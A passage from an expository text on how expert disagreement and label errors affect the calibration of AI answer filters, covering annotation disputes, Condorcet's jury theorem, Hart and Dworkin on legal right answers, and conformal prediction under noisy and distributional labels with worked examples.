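Experts settle many of their disagreements too. In the 2019 sleep study, 36 technologists worked in panels of three, and the panels split on 44% of 10,349 windows. The members then took turns reviewing the disputed windows, without knowing who the others were, and cited a rule from the scoring manual for each decision. After three rounds, they had settled 63% of the disputed windows.

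Panels split more often on recordings with complex signals, but settled those splits more easily. The odds that a split would last were about 1.7 times as high when the signal changed during the 30 seconds. This suggests that a complicated case often has an answer that careful people can find, while a case that straddles two categories may not. Disputes about whether slow brain waves were present were by far the strongest predictor of a lasting split. This link is partly circular, because technologists who end up choosing different stages will usually cite different features.

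The outcome also depends on how the discussion works. In a smaller study, *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three technologists discuss 30 disputed windows face to face. The technologists agreed on all 30, though they could have declared any case irresolvable. The agreed labels matched the original majority vote only moderately (kappa 0.54), and they matched one technologist's original labels barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.02). That technologist may have heard better arguments or may simply have given way. The 2019 study hid participants' identities because its researchers had seen dominant or apparently more expert members sway face-to-face discussions.

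A company should therefore collect private labels before and after a discussion, allow "irresolvable" as an answer, and ask everyone who changes a label why they did. An answer like "I missed the kidney result" is a good sign that the case had one right answer, while "the others seemed sure" is no evidence of that.

Adjudication, in which one more person makes the final decision, is quicker but less informative unless the adjudicator also records why the experts disagreed. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of blood-cancer patients, a senior haematologist recorded the reason, using categories that included errors that would not alter a clinical decision and conclusions that would lead to different care. The researchers dropped a question if the haematologist also declined to answer it. That is sensible for scoring an AI system, but a calibration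 set built this way would leave out some of the questions on which users most need a warning.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers report annotation, lists the common ways to handle disagreement. Majority votes, third annotators, expert adjudication and consensus discussions are all meant to produce a single label, so readers can't tell from the finished dataset whether a single right answer existed. Soft labels, which the survey also lists, keep the full distribution of annotators' labels.

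Later confirmation is the strongest test, when available. A biopsy can show which radiologist was right, and an experiment can settle a dispute between chemists. But a single outcome is poor evidence of whether a decision under risk was right. If the elderly patient takes the blood thinner and has a serious bleed, the specialists who recommended it may still have been right, because they never denied that bleeding was possible. A large trial could establish how often such patients bleed, but not how many bleeds are acceptable to prevent one stroke.

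### The argument over a single truth

Aroyo and Welty think researchers should stop trying to remove disagreement. They list seven "myths" of annotation, including that every example has one correct interpretation and that detailed guidelines help. All their annotators agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They split over one that says people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. The second sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease, so the split is useful information about how clear the sentence is.

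They also show that guidelines can produce agreement on a bad label. One set told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from "the nation's capital" counted as placing her there.

Aroyo and Welty go further, and claim that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative". This is hard to reconcile with their own results, which count some of the experts' judgments as errors and so require a standard other than what the experts thought. They report an accuracy of 81% for crowd workers and 79% for medical experts. In one error they describe, a sentence said that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, and experts marked it as stating that one causes the other because they knew this to be true.

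Their criticism is most convincing when the question is what a sentence expresses. It is less convincing for a question like whether antibiotics cure typhus, because the answer doesn't depend on how anyone reads a sentence. Much of the later debate concerns social and subjective labels, where the criticism has more force. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven conferences, still find a "consensus trap", in which researchers treat human disagreement as a technical fault. A company that guarantees factuality can discard a legitimate minority view, or preserve a plain mistake as if it were a perspective.

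### When a majority is evidence of truth

If a question has one right answer, a majority vote can be good evidence of what that answer is. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each person has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their chances are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

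For five experts who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

If eleven experts independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, their majority answer is right about 92% of the time. But if each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer of a five-person panel is right about 32% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

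The 84% averages over close and unanimous votes. If both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, a three-to-two vote is right only 70% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one. So for the blood-thinner answer, the majority of five specialists is no better evidence than one specialist's opinion. The starting odds also matter. If 90% of a system's answers are correct, an answer that such a panel rejects by three to two still has about a 79% chance of being correct.

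Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't guarantee it, because people who never talk to each other may still share evidence, methods and concepts, and so tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, five specialists learned the same rule from the same teacher and always apply it identically, so their five votes amount to one judgement and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each specialist alone.

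Dietrich and List analyse a less extreme case in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004). In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they all see the same hair. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

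Suppose that the published trials point to the right answer 80% of the time, and that each specialist interprets them correctly five times out of six. Each specialist is then right 70% of the time, as before, but a majority of five is right only 78% of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 80%. The difference is greatest when the vote looks most convincing:

| Vote | Chance the majority is right, independent experts | Chance the majority is right, shared evidence |
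|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 70% | 70% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 80% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 80% |

Experts may also be reliable on average but unreliable on the cases that matter. For example, experts who are right 70% of the time overall could be right 75% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 25% of the time on the remaining tenth, where the evidence misleads most people. On that tenth, a majority of five experts would be right only about 10% of the time.

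Experts can agree and still be wrong, as they were about stomach ulcers. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on stress, diet and excess acid, and many believed that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in patients with ulcers and stomach inflammation. Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984 and developed inflammation himself. Trials later showed that antibiotics could stop ulcers from returning, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The bacterium turned out to be the main cause of ulcers, though some have other causes, such as anti-inflammatory painkillers.

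A panel of stomach specialists in 1980 would almost unanimously have rejected the claim that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. The panel's kappa would have been excellent, and a company that calibrated its filter on the panel's labels could have met a 90% target while removing this true claim. Adding five more specialists would not have helped, because they had read the same textbooks. The company would have learned more from a researcher in another field or from new biopsies.

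### Whether a right answer exists

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann write that the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. Without one, a majority cannot be right. The question of what causes ulcers had a correct answer even while nearly everyone was wrong about it. For some legal and medical questions, philosophers dispute whether a correct answer exists.

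In 1958 H. L. A. Hart wrote that a word has a settled core of meaning and an uncertain edge, which he called the penumbra. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but the word "vehicle" alone doesn't decide whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. His best argument is that people who make rules use general words and can't foresee every situation. If nobody ever decided whether the ban covered toy cars, there may be no existing legal answer to find. A judge then has to use discretion, and so creates law for later cases.

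The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that the law contains principles as well as rules. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man who had poisoned his grandfather claimed an inheritance under the will. The New York statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the property on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought that in almost every hard case, one answer fits best with the whole body of rules, past decisions and principles. His best argument is that disagreement doesn't rule out a right answer, since one can exist even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. The judges in *Riggs* disagreed, yet both sides argued about what the law already required, and neither claimed to be making a free choice.

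Hart's defenders can answer that principles also conflict and that the law contains no common scale for weighing them. Two ideal judges with different moral convictions might each build a consistent account of the law and reach opposite results.

A company can leave this argument unsettled, but it has to decide what its lawyers' votes are evidence of. If Dworkin is right, a vote is evidence about the law, though perhaps weak evidence where lawyers share the same training. If Hart is right about a particular question, the vote is only evidence of professional opinion or of how a court will rule. Even a follower of Dworkin would need a way to identify the right answers before using them to check labels, and in the hardest cases there is no method both sides would accept.

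Vague categories cause a similar problem in diagnosis. Schaekermann and colleagues point out that moving from one stage of sleep to another can take minutes, and that different parts of the brain can be in different stages at the same time. A technologist must still choose one stage for each 30-second window. The best argument against a hidden right answer is that the boundary between stages may not correspond to anything in the sleeping brain.

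A rule can supply the boundary. If a window belongs to whichever stage fills most of it, the technologists only have to measure, and one of them may have measured badly. But they can apply the rule only if they can tell when a stage begins, and that change may itself be gradual. Such rules are also conventions that can change. In 2017 American heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so millions more people counted as having it although their bodies had not changed. Whether such a label is right depends on which version of the rule is used, so that version has to be stated.

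### Which method follows

When a disagreement has one right answer, a wrong label is an error, and the company needs a method that allows for errors in its calibration set. For example, the claim that aspirin protects this patient against stroke as well as a blood thinner has one right answer, because trials have compared the drugs. A specialist who marks it true is mistaken, and the company should not make the label less definite to reflect that view.

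When no answer is settled, correcting the minority would be arbitrary. The claim that the benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding should keep its 0.6 to 0.4 label distribution, and the company needs a method that calibrates to that distribution.

Most calibration sets contain both kinds of claim, and the votes on a single claim can include both slips and real differences of opinion. Suppose every specialist agrees, but each marks the wrong box 5% of the time. About 40% of ten-person panels will then include at least one apparent dissenter. A nine-to-one vote could therefore reflect a slip or a considered minority view.

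Statistics alone may not show whether a disagreement hides one right answer. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tried to estimate how much of an AI model's error in recognising emotions comes from human disagreement that no model could predict, using a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text. The estimate ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. After a correction for careless labels, the only claim that passed Inoshita's strictest checks was that the share is at least about 33%.

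When a disagreement mixes errors with real differences of opinion, the company should first remove the errors it can find and supply any missing context. It should then allow for the remaining errors without erasing the real differences. The dissenters and a random sample of the majority should both relabel the case, without being told how the others voted. If only the dissenters are asked, some will take the request as a hint that they were wrong and drop a considered view, and the majority's errors will go unnoticed.

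## Calibrating when one answer is right but the labels contain errors

Large calibration sets nearly always contain some plain mistakes, such as a specialist's approval of the claim that aspirin protects against stroke as effectively as a blood thinner. In the conference talk *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Romano (2023) cites an analysis of ten heavily used datasets in which 3.4% of the labels were wrong on average. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figure was 6%.

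Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of labels like those in the calibration set, including the wrong ones, but a user wants coverage of the true answer. The gap between the two depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on which labels are wrong.

### Random mistakes usually raise coverage

In the earlier example with 19 skin patients, the threshold was the 18th smallest score, 0.80. Suppose one of those patients had eczema and the model gave eczema a probability of 0.90, but the doctor recorded a drug reaction by mistake, and the model gave that 0.02. The patient's score rises from 0.10 to 0.98. The old 18th score is now the 17th, and the threshold rises to the next score up, say 0.88. The new patient's prediction set, which was eczema and psoriasis, now also includes a fungal infection, which scores 0.85. A random wrong label usually fits the model's output badly, so it gets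 a high score and makes the method more cautious.

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on a single annotator's label for each of 2,000 images and took the majority label as the truth for the other 8,000. The single annotator's label differed from the majority label on about 5% of images. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, compared with 90% when they calibrated on majority labels. The extra coverage came from larger sets. For one photograph of a car, the set grew from "car" to "car, ship, cat". The majority label of 50 people is a good stand-in for the truth about cats and cars, but not for the truth on every question, as the history of stomach ulcers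 shows.

The general result is in a later version of the work, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*. Write s for the score of the true label and s̃ for the score of the recorded label. If

P(s̃ ≤ t) ≤ P(s ≤ t) for every t,

then coverage of the truth is at least 1 − α. The proof takes two steps. The threshold q comes from recorded labels, so the recorded label of a new case scores at or below q with probability at least 1 − α. By the assumption, the true label does so at least as often. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) gives a weaker condition, in which the inequality has to hold only at the threshold the method actually selects. A company can't check either condition directly, because it doesn't know the scores of the true labels.

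It can sometimes reason about them, however. Suppose that with probability ε, an annotator replaces the true label with one drawn at random from all K labels. A prediction set with m labels contains a random label with probability m/K. If the set contains the truth with probability c, it contains the recorded label with probability

(1 − ε)c + ε(m/K).

If the model ranks the labels in the right order, the set consists of the m most likely labels, so c is at least m/K. Recorded labels are then covered no more often than true ones, so a method that covers 90% of recorded labels covers at least 90% of true ones. Einbinder and colleagues also prove an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) + ε(K − 1)/K. With ten labels, 5% random replacements and sets of two labels on average, solving the formula for c gives (0.90 − 0.01)/0.95, or about 94%. The researchers' simulation with ten classes and 5% random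 errors also gave about 94%.

### Mistakes that lower coverage

In the same simulation, Einbinder and colleagues relabelled cases from the rarest class as the most common one, then did the same with the next rarest, and so on, until 5% of the labels were wrong. This time coverage fell below 90%. They note that such mistakes are not unusual in medicine, where few scans are abnormal and annotators tend to mark an abnormal one as normal.

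Suppose a model gives a melanoma a probability of 0.85 of being a harmless mole and 0.10 of being melanoma. The correct label has a score of 0.90, which would raise the threshold. If the doctor also mistakes it for a mole, the recorded score is 0.15, and the calibration counts the case as one the model got right.

Label errors do the most harm when they match the model's own mistakes. When Einbinder and colleagues changed 5% of the labels from the truth to the model's wrong prediction, coverage fell to about 85% with the usual score and to about 87% with a score that adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as likely as the one being scored. They consider such patterns unlikely in practice unless someone is attacking the system.

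That seems too optimistic for AI answers. Someone labeling skin photographs can choose a diagnosis without seeing the model's, but someone labeling text has to read the model's claim before judging it. If the claim is false but fluent and plausible, the most likely mistake is to accept it. There is a similar risk when one language model labels another's text, as happens in much of the calibration data for text, because both models may have learned the same falsehood.

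Einbinder and colleagues also prove that whenever mistakes change how often each label appears, some score function gives lower coverage of the truth than correct labels would. One such function gives a score of 0 to every label that annotators use too often and 1 to all the others. Suppose 88% of patients are normal but annotators write "normal" for 93%. With correct labels, only 88% of the calibration scores are 0, so a 90% target requires a threshold of 1 and every prediction set contains all the labels. With the annotators' labels, 93% of the scores are 0, so the threshold is 0 and every patient's set contains only "normal", which is right 88% of the time. Nobody would use a score that ignores the patient, and small mistakes may lower coverage without bringing it under the target, but the result rules out a general proof that label errors are safe for every score.

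### How much coverage mistakes can cost

A simple argument limits the damage from any pattern of mistakes. Suppose the recorded label differs from the truth with probability at most ε, and imagine that the same annotators also label the new case. The prediction set contains their label with probability at least 1 − α. It can contain their label and miss the truth only if the two differ, which happens with probability at most ε. Therefore

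P(the set contains the truth) ≥ 1 − α − ε.

With a 90% target and 5% of labels wrong, coverage of the truth is at least 85%. Coverage fell to about 85% in Einbinder and colleagues' worst-case simulation, so this lower limit can't be raised without knowing more about the errors.

To guarantee 90% coverage of the truth, a company can therefore calibrate with a permitted error rate of α − ε, which here means a 95% target. If ε is as large as α, the company can meet the guarantee only by listing every label or deleting every answer.

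The formula for this correction in the 2022 version has a plus sign where it should have a minus. Einbinder and colleagues give the new error rate as α′ = α + nε/(n + 1), and state that calibrating at α′ gives at least 1 − α coverage of the truth. But raising the permitted error rate makes the method less cautious. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and a large calibration set, α′ is about 0.15, so the method would cover only 85% of recorded labels and possibly as few as 80% of true ones. The 2024 version keeps the plus sign and doubles the correction, to α + 2nε/(n + 1), which would lower coverage of recorded labels to about 80%. Using either formula therefore gives a weaker guarantee than making no correction.

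### Lenient and strict mistakes in text

Annotators make a lenient mistake when they approve a filtered answer that contains a false claim, and a strict mistake when they reject one that is entirely true. The share of filtered answers that are correct equals the share that annotators approve, minus the lenient mistakes, plus the strict ones. If annotators approve 90% of filtered answers, and 5% of all filtered answers are lenient mistakes, the guarantee falls from 90% to 85%. Strict mistakes can only raise that figure, so the ε in the general bound can be the rate of lenient mistakes alone.

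The 5% here is a share of all answers. If annotators instead approve 5% of the *wrong* answers and never reject a correct one, 90% approval means that about 89.5% of answers are correct, a negligible difference. If they approve half of the wrong answers, only 80% are correct. A company that hears "our annotators have a 5% error rate" needs to ask which answers the 5% is a share of.

Label errors also change the thresholds. When the disputed claim counted as supported, the false claim about aspirin set the blood-thinner answer's threshold at 0.40. If an annotator wrongly accepts the aspirin claim, the threshold falls to zero and the calibration treats the unfiltered answer as safe. If an annotator wrongly rejects the true claim about kidney function, the threshold rises to 0.60, which deletes that claim. Wrongly rejecting the highest-scoring claim raises the threshold to 0.95 and deletes the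 whole answer.

Strict mistakes also accumulate faster. Annotators wrongly reject a true answer if they slip on just one claim, but they approve a false answer only if they miss every false claim in it. If an answer has seven true claims and annotators wrongly reject each one 2% of the time, about 13% of such answers will contain a strict mistake. With α = 0.1, that is enough for strict mistakes to determine the final threshold.

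Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, measured the cost of random mistakes for AI descriptions of photographs. Their method deletes doubtful claims so that the expected share of false claims stays low. They aimed for 10%, although the formal guarantee is 17% because the method tries many thresholds. They calibrated on 400 images, flipped some of the claim labels at random, and checked the results on 100 other images with the original labels:

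| Calibration labels flipped | Share of false claims | Answers with every claim deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77% |

The filter became safer but much less useful. True and false claims were equally likely to have their labels flipped, but most claims that pass a filter are true, so most of the mistakes were strict, marking true claims as false. If 5 of 100 remaining claims are false and annotators flip 10% of the labels at random, they mark on average 9.5 true claims as false and 0.5 false claims as true. The share of false claims then appears to be 14% instead of 5%, so the method raises the threshold.

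*SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI judges that choose the better of two answers. When up to 20% of the human preference labels were flipped at random, the error rate among accepted judgements stayed below its 10% target. But at 20%, many versions of the system accepted almost no judgements.

Systematic leniency has the opposite effect, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn. Suppose 15 of 100 remaining claims are false, and annotators overlook ten of them but make no other mistakes. The share of false claims then appears to be 5%, so the method doesn't raise the threshold. When they checked GPT-5.4's labels, a human annotator agreed on 86% of 372 claims, but it's unclear from this figure whether the model more often accepted false claims or rejected true ones.

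### Correcting the threshold for known mistakes

If the label errors are random, ignoring them keeps the guarantee valid but makes the threshold stricter than necessary. Several recent methods remove some of the excess strictness by working out which threshold correct labels would have given.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, use the formula for random replacement in reverse. For any threshold, the calibration set shows how often the prediction sets contain the recorded label and how large they are on average. The estimated coverage of the truth is then

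(coverage of recorded labels − ε × average set size / K) / (1 − ε).

The method tries many thresholds and picks the one where this estimate equals the target. Suppose the target is 90%, there are ten possible labels, and annotators replace 20% of the true labels with one drawn at random from the ten. At some threshold, the sets contain 76% of the recorded labels and have two labels on average. The estimate is then (0.76 − 0.04)/0.8, or 90%, so the method picks that threshold. Without the correction, it would have to raise the threshold until the sets contained 90% of the recorded labels, including the random ones. Even if every set contained the truth, the sets would need at least five labels on average.

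The estimate has sampling error, so a strict guarantee needs a safety margin. With 1,000 calibration cases and 20% of labels replaced, Penso and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 6 percentage points for a guarantee that holds for 90% of calibration sets. A company would have to aim for about 96% to guarantee 90%. In their experiments, though, the method reached its target without the margin.

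Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, had earlier adjusted the scores instead, blending the score of the recorded label with the average score of all the labels. They tested this on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, after replacing 20% of the labels at random. For a 90% target, the results with one common score were:

| Calibration | Average set size | Coverage of the truth |
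|---|---|---|
| Labels with errors, no correction | 5.10 | 95.4% |
| Labels with errors, corrected | 4.37 | 92.4% |
| Correct labels | 3.95 | 90.2% |

A doctor has little use for a list of five out of seven diagnoses, and the correction removed about two-thirds of the excess. The gain can be much larger when there are many labels. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) updates the threshold after every new case. On ImageNet photographs with 15% random label errors, the average set shrank from 171 labels to 13, and coverage came within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

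The same algebra applies when annotators approve or reject text. Suppose annotators approve 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones. When 90% of the filtered answers are correct, they will approve 83% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). The company could then calibrate to 83% approval instead of 90% and delete fewer true claims. But if annotators actually approve 60% of wrong answers, 83% approval means only about 77% of the answers are correct.

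### What the corrections need to know

All of these corrections depend on knowing how annotators make mistakes. The simplest ones assume that replacements are random and that the company knows their rate. Penso and colleagues also give a version for other patterns of error, which needs a table of how often each true label is recorded as each possible label. This version assumes that mistakes depend only on the true label. They describe two methods from 2024 that also require knowing how common each label is among both the true and the recorded labels.

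A wrong assumption can cost more coverage than the original mistakes. In the ten-label example, the company chose a threshold on the assumption that annotators had replaced 20% of labels at random. If the sets at that threshold contain 76% of the recorded labels and have two labels on average, coverage of the truth depends on what the annotators really did:

| Actual mistakes | Coverage of the truth |
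|---|---|
| 20% replaced at random | 90% |
| 10% replaced at random | 82% |
| 5% replaced at random | 79% |
| 20% replaced by a lookalike diagnosis that is in the set whenever the true one is | 76% |

The last row is the most realistic for experts, who confuse similar conditions, such as eczema and psoriasis, far more often than unrelated ones. Such mistakes barely widen the prediction sets, so a correction has little excess to remove. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports the same danger when the prediction is a number. Assuming too little noise made the intervals too wide, while assuming too much made them too narrow and lowered coverage. A company that is unsure of the noise rate should therefore use a low estimate.

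Some methods try to avoid this problem by using other information. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) builds on a method that uses privileged information, meaning facts available for the calibration cases but not for new ones. An annotator's experience, for example, could help explain which labels are wrong. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) presents a method for cleaning the labels themselves. On real data, this method reduced the share of wrong labels from 4.6% to below 0.9%, and the prediction sets became smaller. Cleaning is risky if it drops doubtful cases, because the remaining calibration cases will be easier than the ones users bring.

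The error rate is known exactly when an organisation adds random mistakes on purpose to protect people's privacy, an example that Penso and colleagues mention. To estimate how often doctors make mistakes, a company could compare their labels with biopsy results on a subset of patients. The subset needs to be fairly large, because if the company checks 60 approved answers against a reliable source and finds no lenient mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

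Disagreement between annotators can't replace such a check. Two HealthBench physicians gave different marks to the same answer about 22% of the time. If every answer had one right mark, each split would contain one wrong mark, so the average error rate would be at least 11%. It could be much higher, because physicians who make the same mistake don't disagree. Even at 11%, the general bound would reduce a 90% guarantee to 79%, and no stricter target could restore it to 90%. The errors would also be concentrated in the middling answers, which would violate the assumption that mistakes don't depend on the case.

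The company can't calculate an error rate for a contested case. If three heart specialists accept the claim that the benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding and two reject it, 40% of their labels are wrong if the majority is right, and 60% if the minority is. No biopsy or trial can show which figure to use, and if the question has no single right answer, neither figure applies. Ignoring the problem was the cautious choice for random mistakes, but the company can't assume the same here. Stutz and colleagues found too little coverage when they calibrated on dermatologists' voted labels.

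## Calibrating to the spread of expert judgements

Stutz and colleagues calibrate to the label distribution instead of the voted label, so the experts who lose a vote still affect the threshold.

Suppose three of five experts choose label A and two choose B. For voted coverage, a prediction set scores 1 if it contains A and 0 if it doesn't. For aggregated coverage, its score is the share of experts whose labels it contains:

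| Prediction set | Voted coverage | Aggregated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 0.6 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.4 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |

A system's coverage is the average of these scores over all cases. Aggregated coverage of 90% therefore means that if we pick a patient at random and then one of the experts at random, the set contains that expert's label 90% of the time.

Suppose five experts are unanimous on 80% of cases and split three to two on the rest. A system that always returns only the majority's label has voted coverage of 100% and aggregated coverage of 92%, because it misses two of the five experts' labels on a fifth of the cases. If it returns the majority's label only 90% of the time, equally often on clear and contested cases, and otherwise returns a label nobody chose, its aggregated coverage is about 83%. The company could truthfully advertise 90% voted coverage, but a randomly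 chosen expert would find their own label missing about one time in six.

### From votes and rankings to a label distribution

If each expert gives one label, counting the labels gives the label distribution. But dermatologists often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain what they see. Stutz and colleagues convert these lists into a distribution using inverse rank normalisation. A condition in first place gets a weight of 1, one in second place 1/2, one in third place 1/3, and so on. Tied conditions share the weight for their place, and conditions that the dermatologist rules out get 0. They then add up each condition's weights across the dermatologists and divide by the total for all conditions.

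Here is an invented example with three dermatologists:

| Ranking | Eczema | Psoriasis | Fungal infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema, then psoriasis | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Eczema and psoriasis tied, then fungal infection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Psoriasis only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total weight | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Parts of the rule are debatable. A second-ranked diagnosis gets the same weight whether the doctor thinks it almost as likely as the first or barely possible. Doctors who list more diagnoses have more influence. The one who named only psoriasis contributed a total weight of 1, while the other two contributed 1.5 each. The rule also doesn't distinguish each doctor's own doubt from disagreement between doctors. If every doctor ranks eczema and psoriasis equal first, the distribution is the same as if half were sure of eczema and half were sure of psoriasis.

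Stutz and colleagues say that the right rule depends on the application, and they don't claim that this one is the best. They also suggest resampling the experts at random, with replacement, because another panel might have produced a different distribution.

### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Stutz and colleagues call their method Monte Carlo conformal prediction because it draws labels at random. In the earlier example with 19 skin patients and α = 0.1, the method draws m labels for each patient from that patient's label distribution. With m = 10, a patient whose distribution is 0.6 eczema and 0.4 psoriasis gets about six eczema labels and four psoriasis labels.

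Each drawn label then gets the usual score, one minus the probability the model gave it. For this patient, if the model gave eczema a probability of 0.90 and psoriasis 0.05, the eczema labels score 0.10 and the psoriasis labels score 0.95. A calibration set with voted labels would contain only the 0.10 score for this patient.

The method pools all m × n scores and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position m(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here 10 × 20 × 0.9 = 180, so the threshold is the 180th smallest of 190 scores.

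With m = 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Each calibration case has one label drawn from its distribution, and the new case's label is drawn the same way. The pairs are therefore exchangeable, and aggregated coverage is at least 1 − α.

Aggregated coverage requires only one expert per case, provided the company picks that expert at random from the pool whose judgement it wants to cover. For a fixed budget, getting one opinion on each of many cases usually gives a more stable threshold than getting several opinions on each of fewer cases, because opinions on the same case overlap. But with only one opinion per case, the company can't see which cases are contested.

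If the company already has several opinions per case, drawing only one wastes the others and makes the threshold depend partly on chance. Stutz and colleagues found that drawing more labels made coverage vary less, especially with small calibration sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) applies the method to text generation, using several human labels where they exist and a single label elsewhere.

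### The dermatology study

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on 1,949 dermatology cases, each with up to six photographs, and 419 possible skin conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case. The voted label was the condition with the largest share after inverse rank normalisation. The image classifier's three most probable conditions included this label 72.6% of the time, so the researchers chose a coverage target of 73%.

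They repeated the experiment with 100 random splits into calibration and test cases:

| Calibration | Aggregated coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Voted labels | about 62% | 2.66 |
| Monte Carlo, 10 labels per case | about 73% | 4.57 |

Calibrating on voted labels achieved 73% coverage of those labels, but covered individual dermatologists' opinions much less often. Some of the voted labels were also arbitrary, because quite a few cases had a tie for first place. The sets omitted some conditions, including melanoma in a case where the experts had listed it.

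The correction added almost two diagnoses to the average list. It also raised voted coverage, and the gap between the two kinds of coverage stayed about the same, so voted coverage must have been roughly 84% afterward. Because both methods use the same scores and apply one threshold to every patient, a company could get nearly the same lists by calibrating on voted labels with a target of 84%. However, it would need the label distributions to know that 84% was the right target.

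Monte Carlo conformal prediction raises the threshold for every patient, including those whose diagnosis no dermatologist disputes, and does not identify contested cases. Even after the correction, some sets in the researchers' examples missed conditions that the experts considered plausible. The researchers suggest using a higher target to address this.

### Why the original proof promised only 1 − 2α

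When the calibration set contains each patient m ≥ 2 times, Stutz and colleagues' proof guarantees aggregated coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. The ordinary proof fails because the new patient appears only once, so the data are no longer exchangeable.

Their proof uses p-values instead. The p-value of a candidate diagnosis is the share of all scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own. With 19 calibration scores, a candidate that scores higher than 18 of them has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.1. Listing every diagnosis with a p-value above α gives the same set as the threshold.

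With m labels per case, each candidate has m p-values, one for each round of draws, and pooling the scores is equivalent to averaging these p-values. Each p-value is valid, meaning that for the correct label it is at or below α no more than a fraction α of the time, but the average of valid p-values may not be valid.

Suppose one p-value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Let a second p-value be 0.2 minus the first when the first is below 0.2, and equal to the first otherwise. Each is below 0.1 10% of the time. But their average is exactly 0.1 whenever the first is below 0.2, so a method that rejects labels whose average is 0.1 or less would reject the correct one 20% of the time. A theorem from the 1980s shows that averaging can at most double the error rate, which gives the 1 − 2α.

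The p-values in Monte Carlo conformal prediction come from the same patients and tend to rise and fall together, so they can't offset each other this neatly. Average coverage was close to 1 − α in Stutz and colleagues' experiments.

They also offered a version with a stronger proof, which splits the calibration cases into two parts. The method uses the first part to calculate averaged p-values. For each case in the second part, it draws one label and calculates that label's averaged p-value. Together, these values show how often the averages for real labels fall below any given level. The method corrects for this and adds a safety margin for sampling error. Coverage is then at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is the permitted chance that the margin is too small. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 89.1%. With fewer than 265 cases in the second part, however, the margin exceeds 10 percentage points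 and the method lists every diagnosis.

In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) had too few labelled images for another split, so they replaced the average with the largest of the m p-values. This is the same as making a prediction set for each of the m rounds of draws and taking their union. The union has coverage of at least 1 − α because it contains the first round's set, which already has that coverage.

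The combined set can only grow as m increases, so additional labels make the lists longer when they should make them more precise. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) use the largest p-value for a different problem, where the new case may come from any of several populations. They found that this gave much larger sets with ordinary scores than with scores designed for the purpose.

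### Conformal risk control

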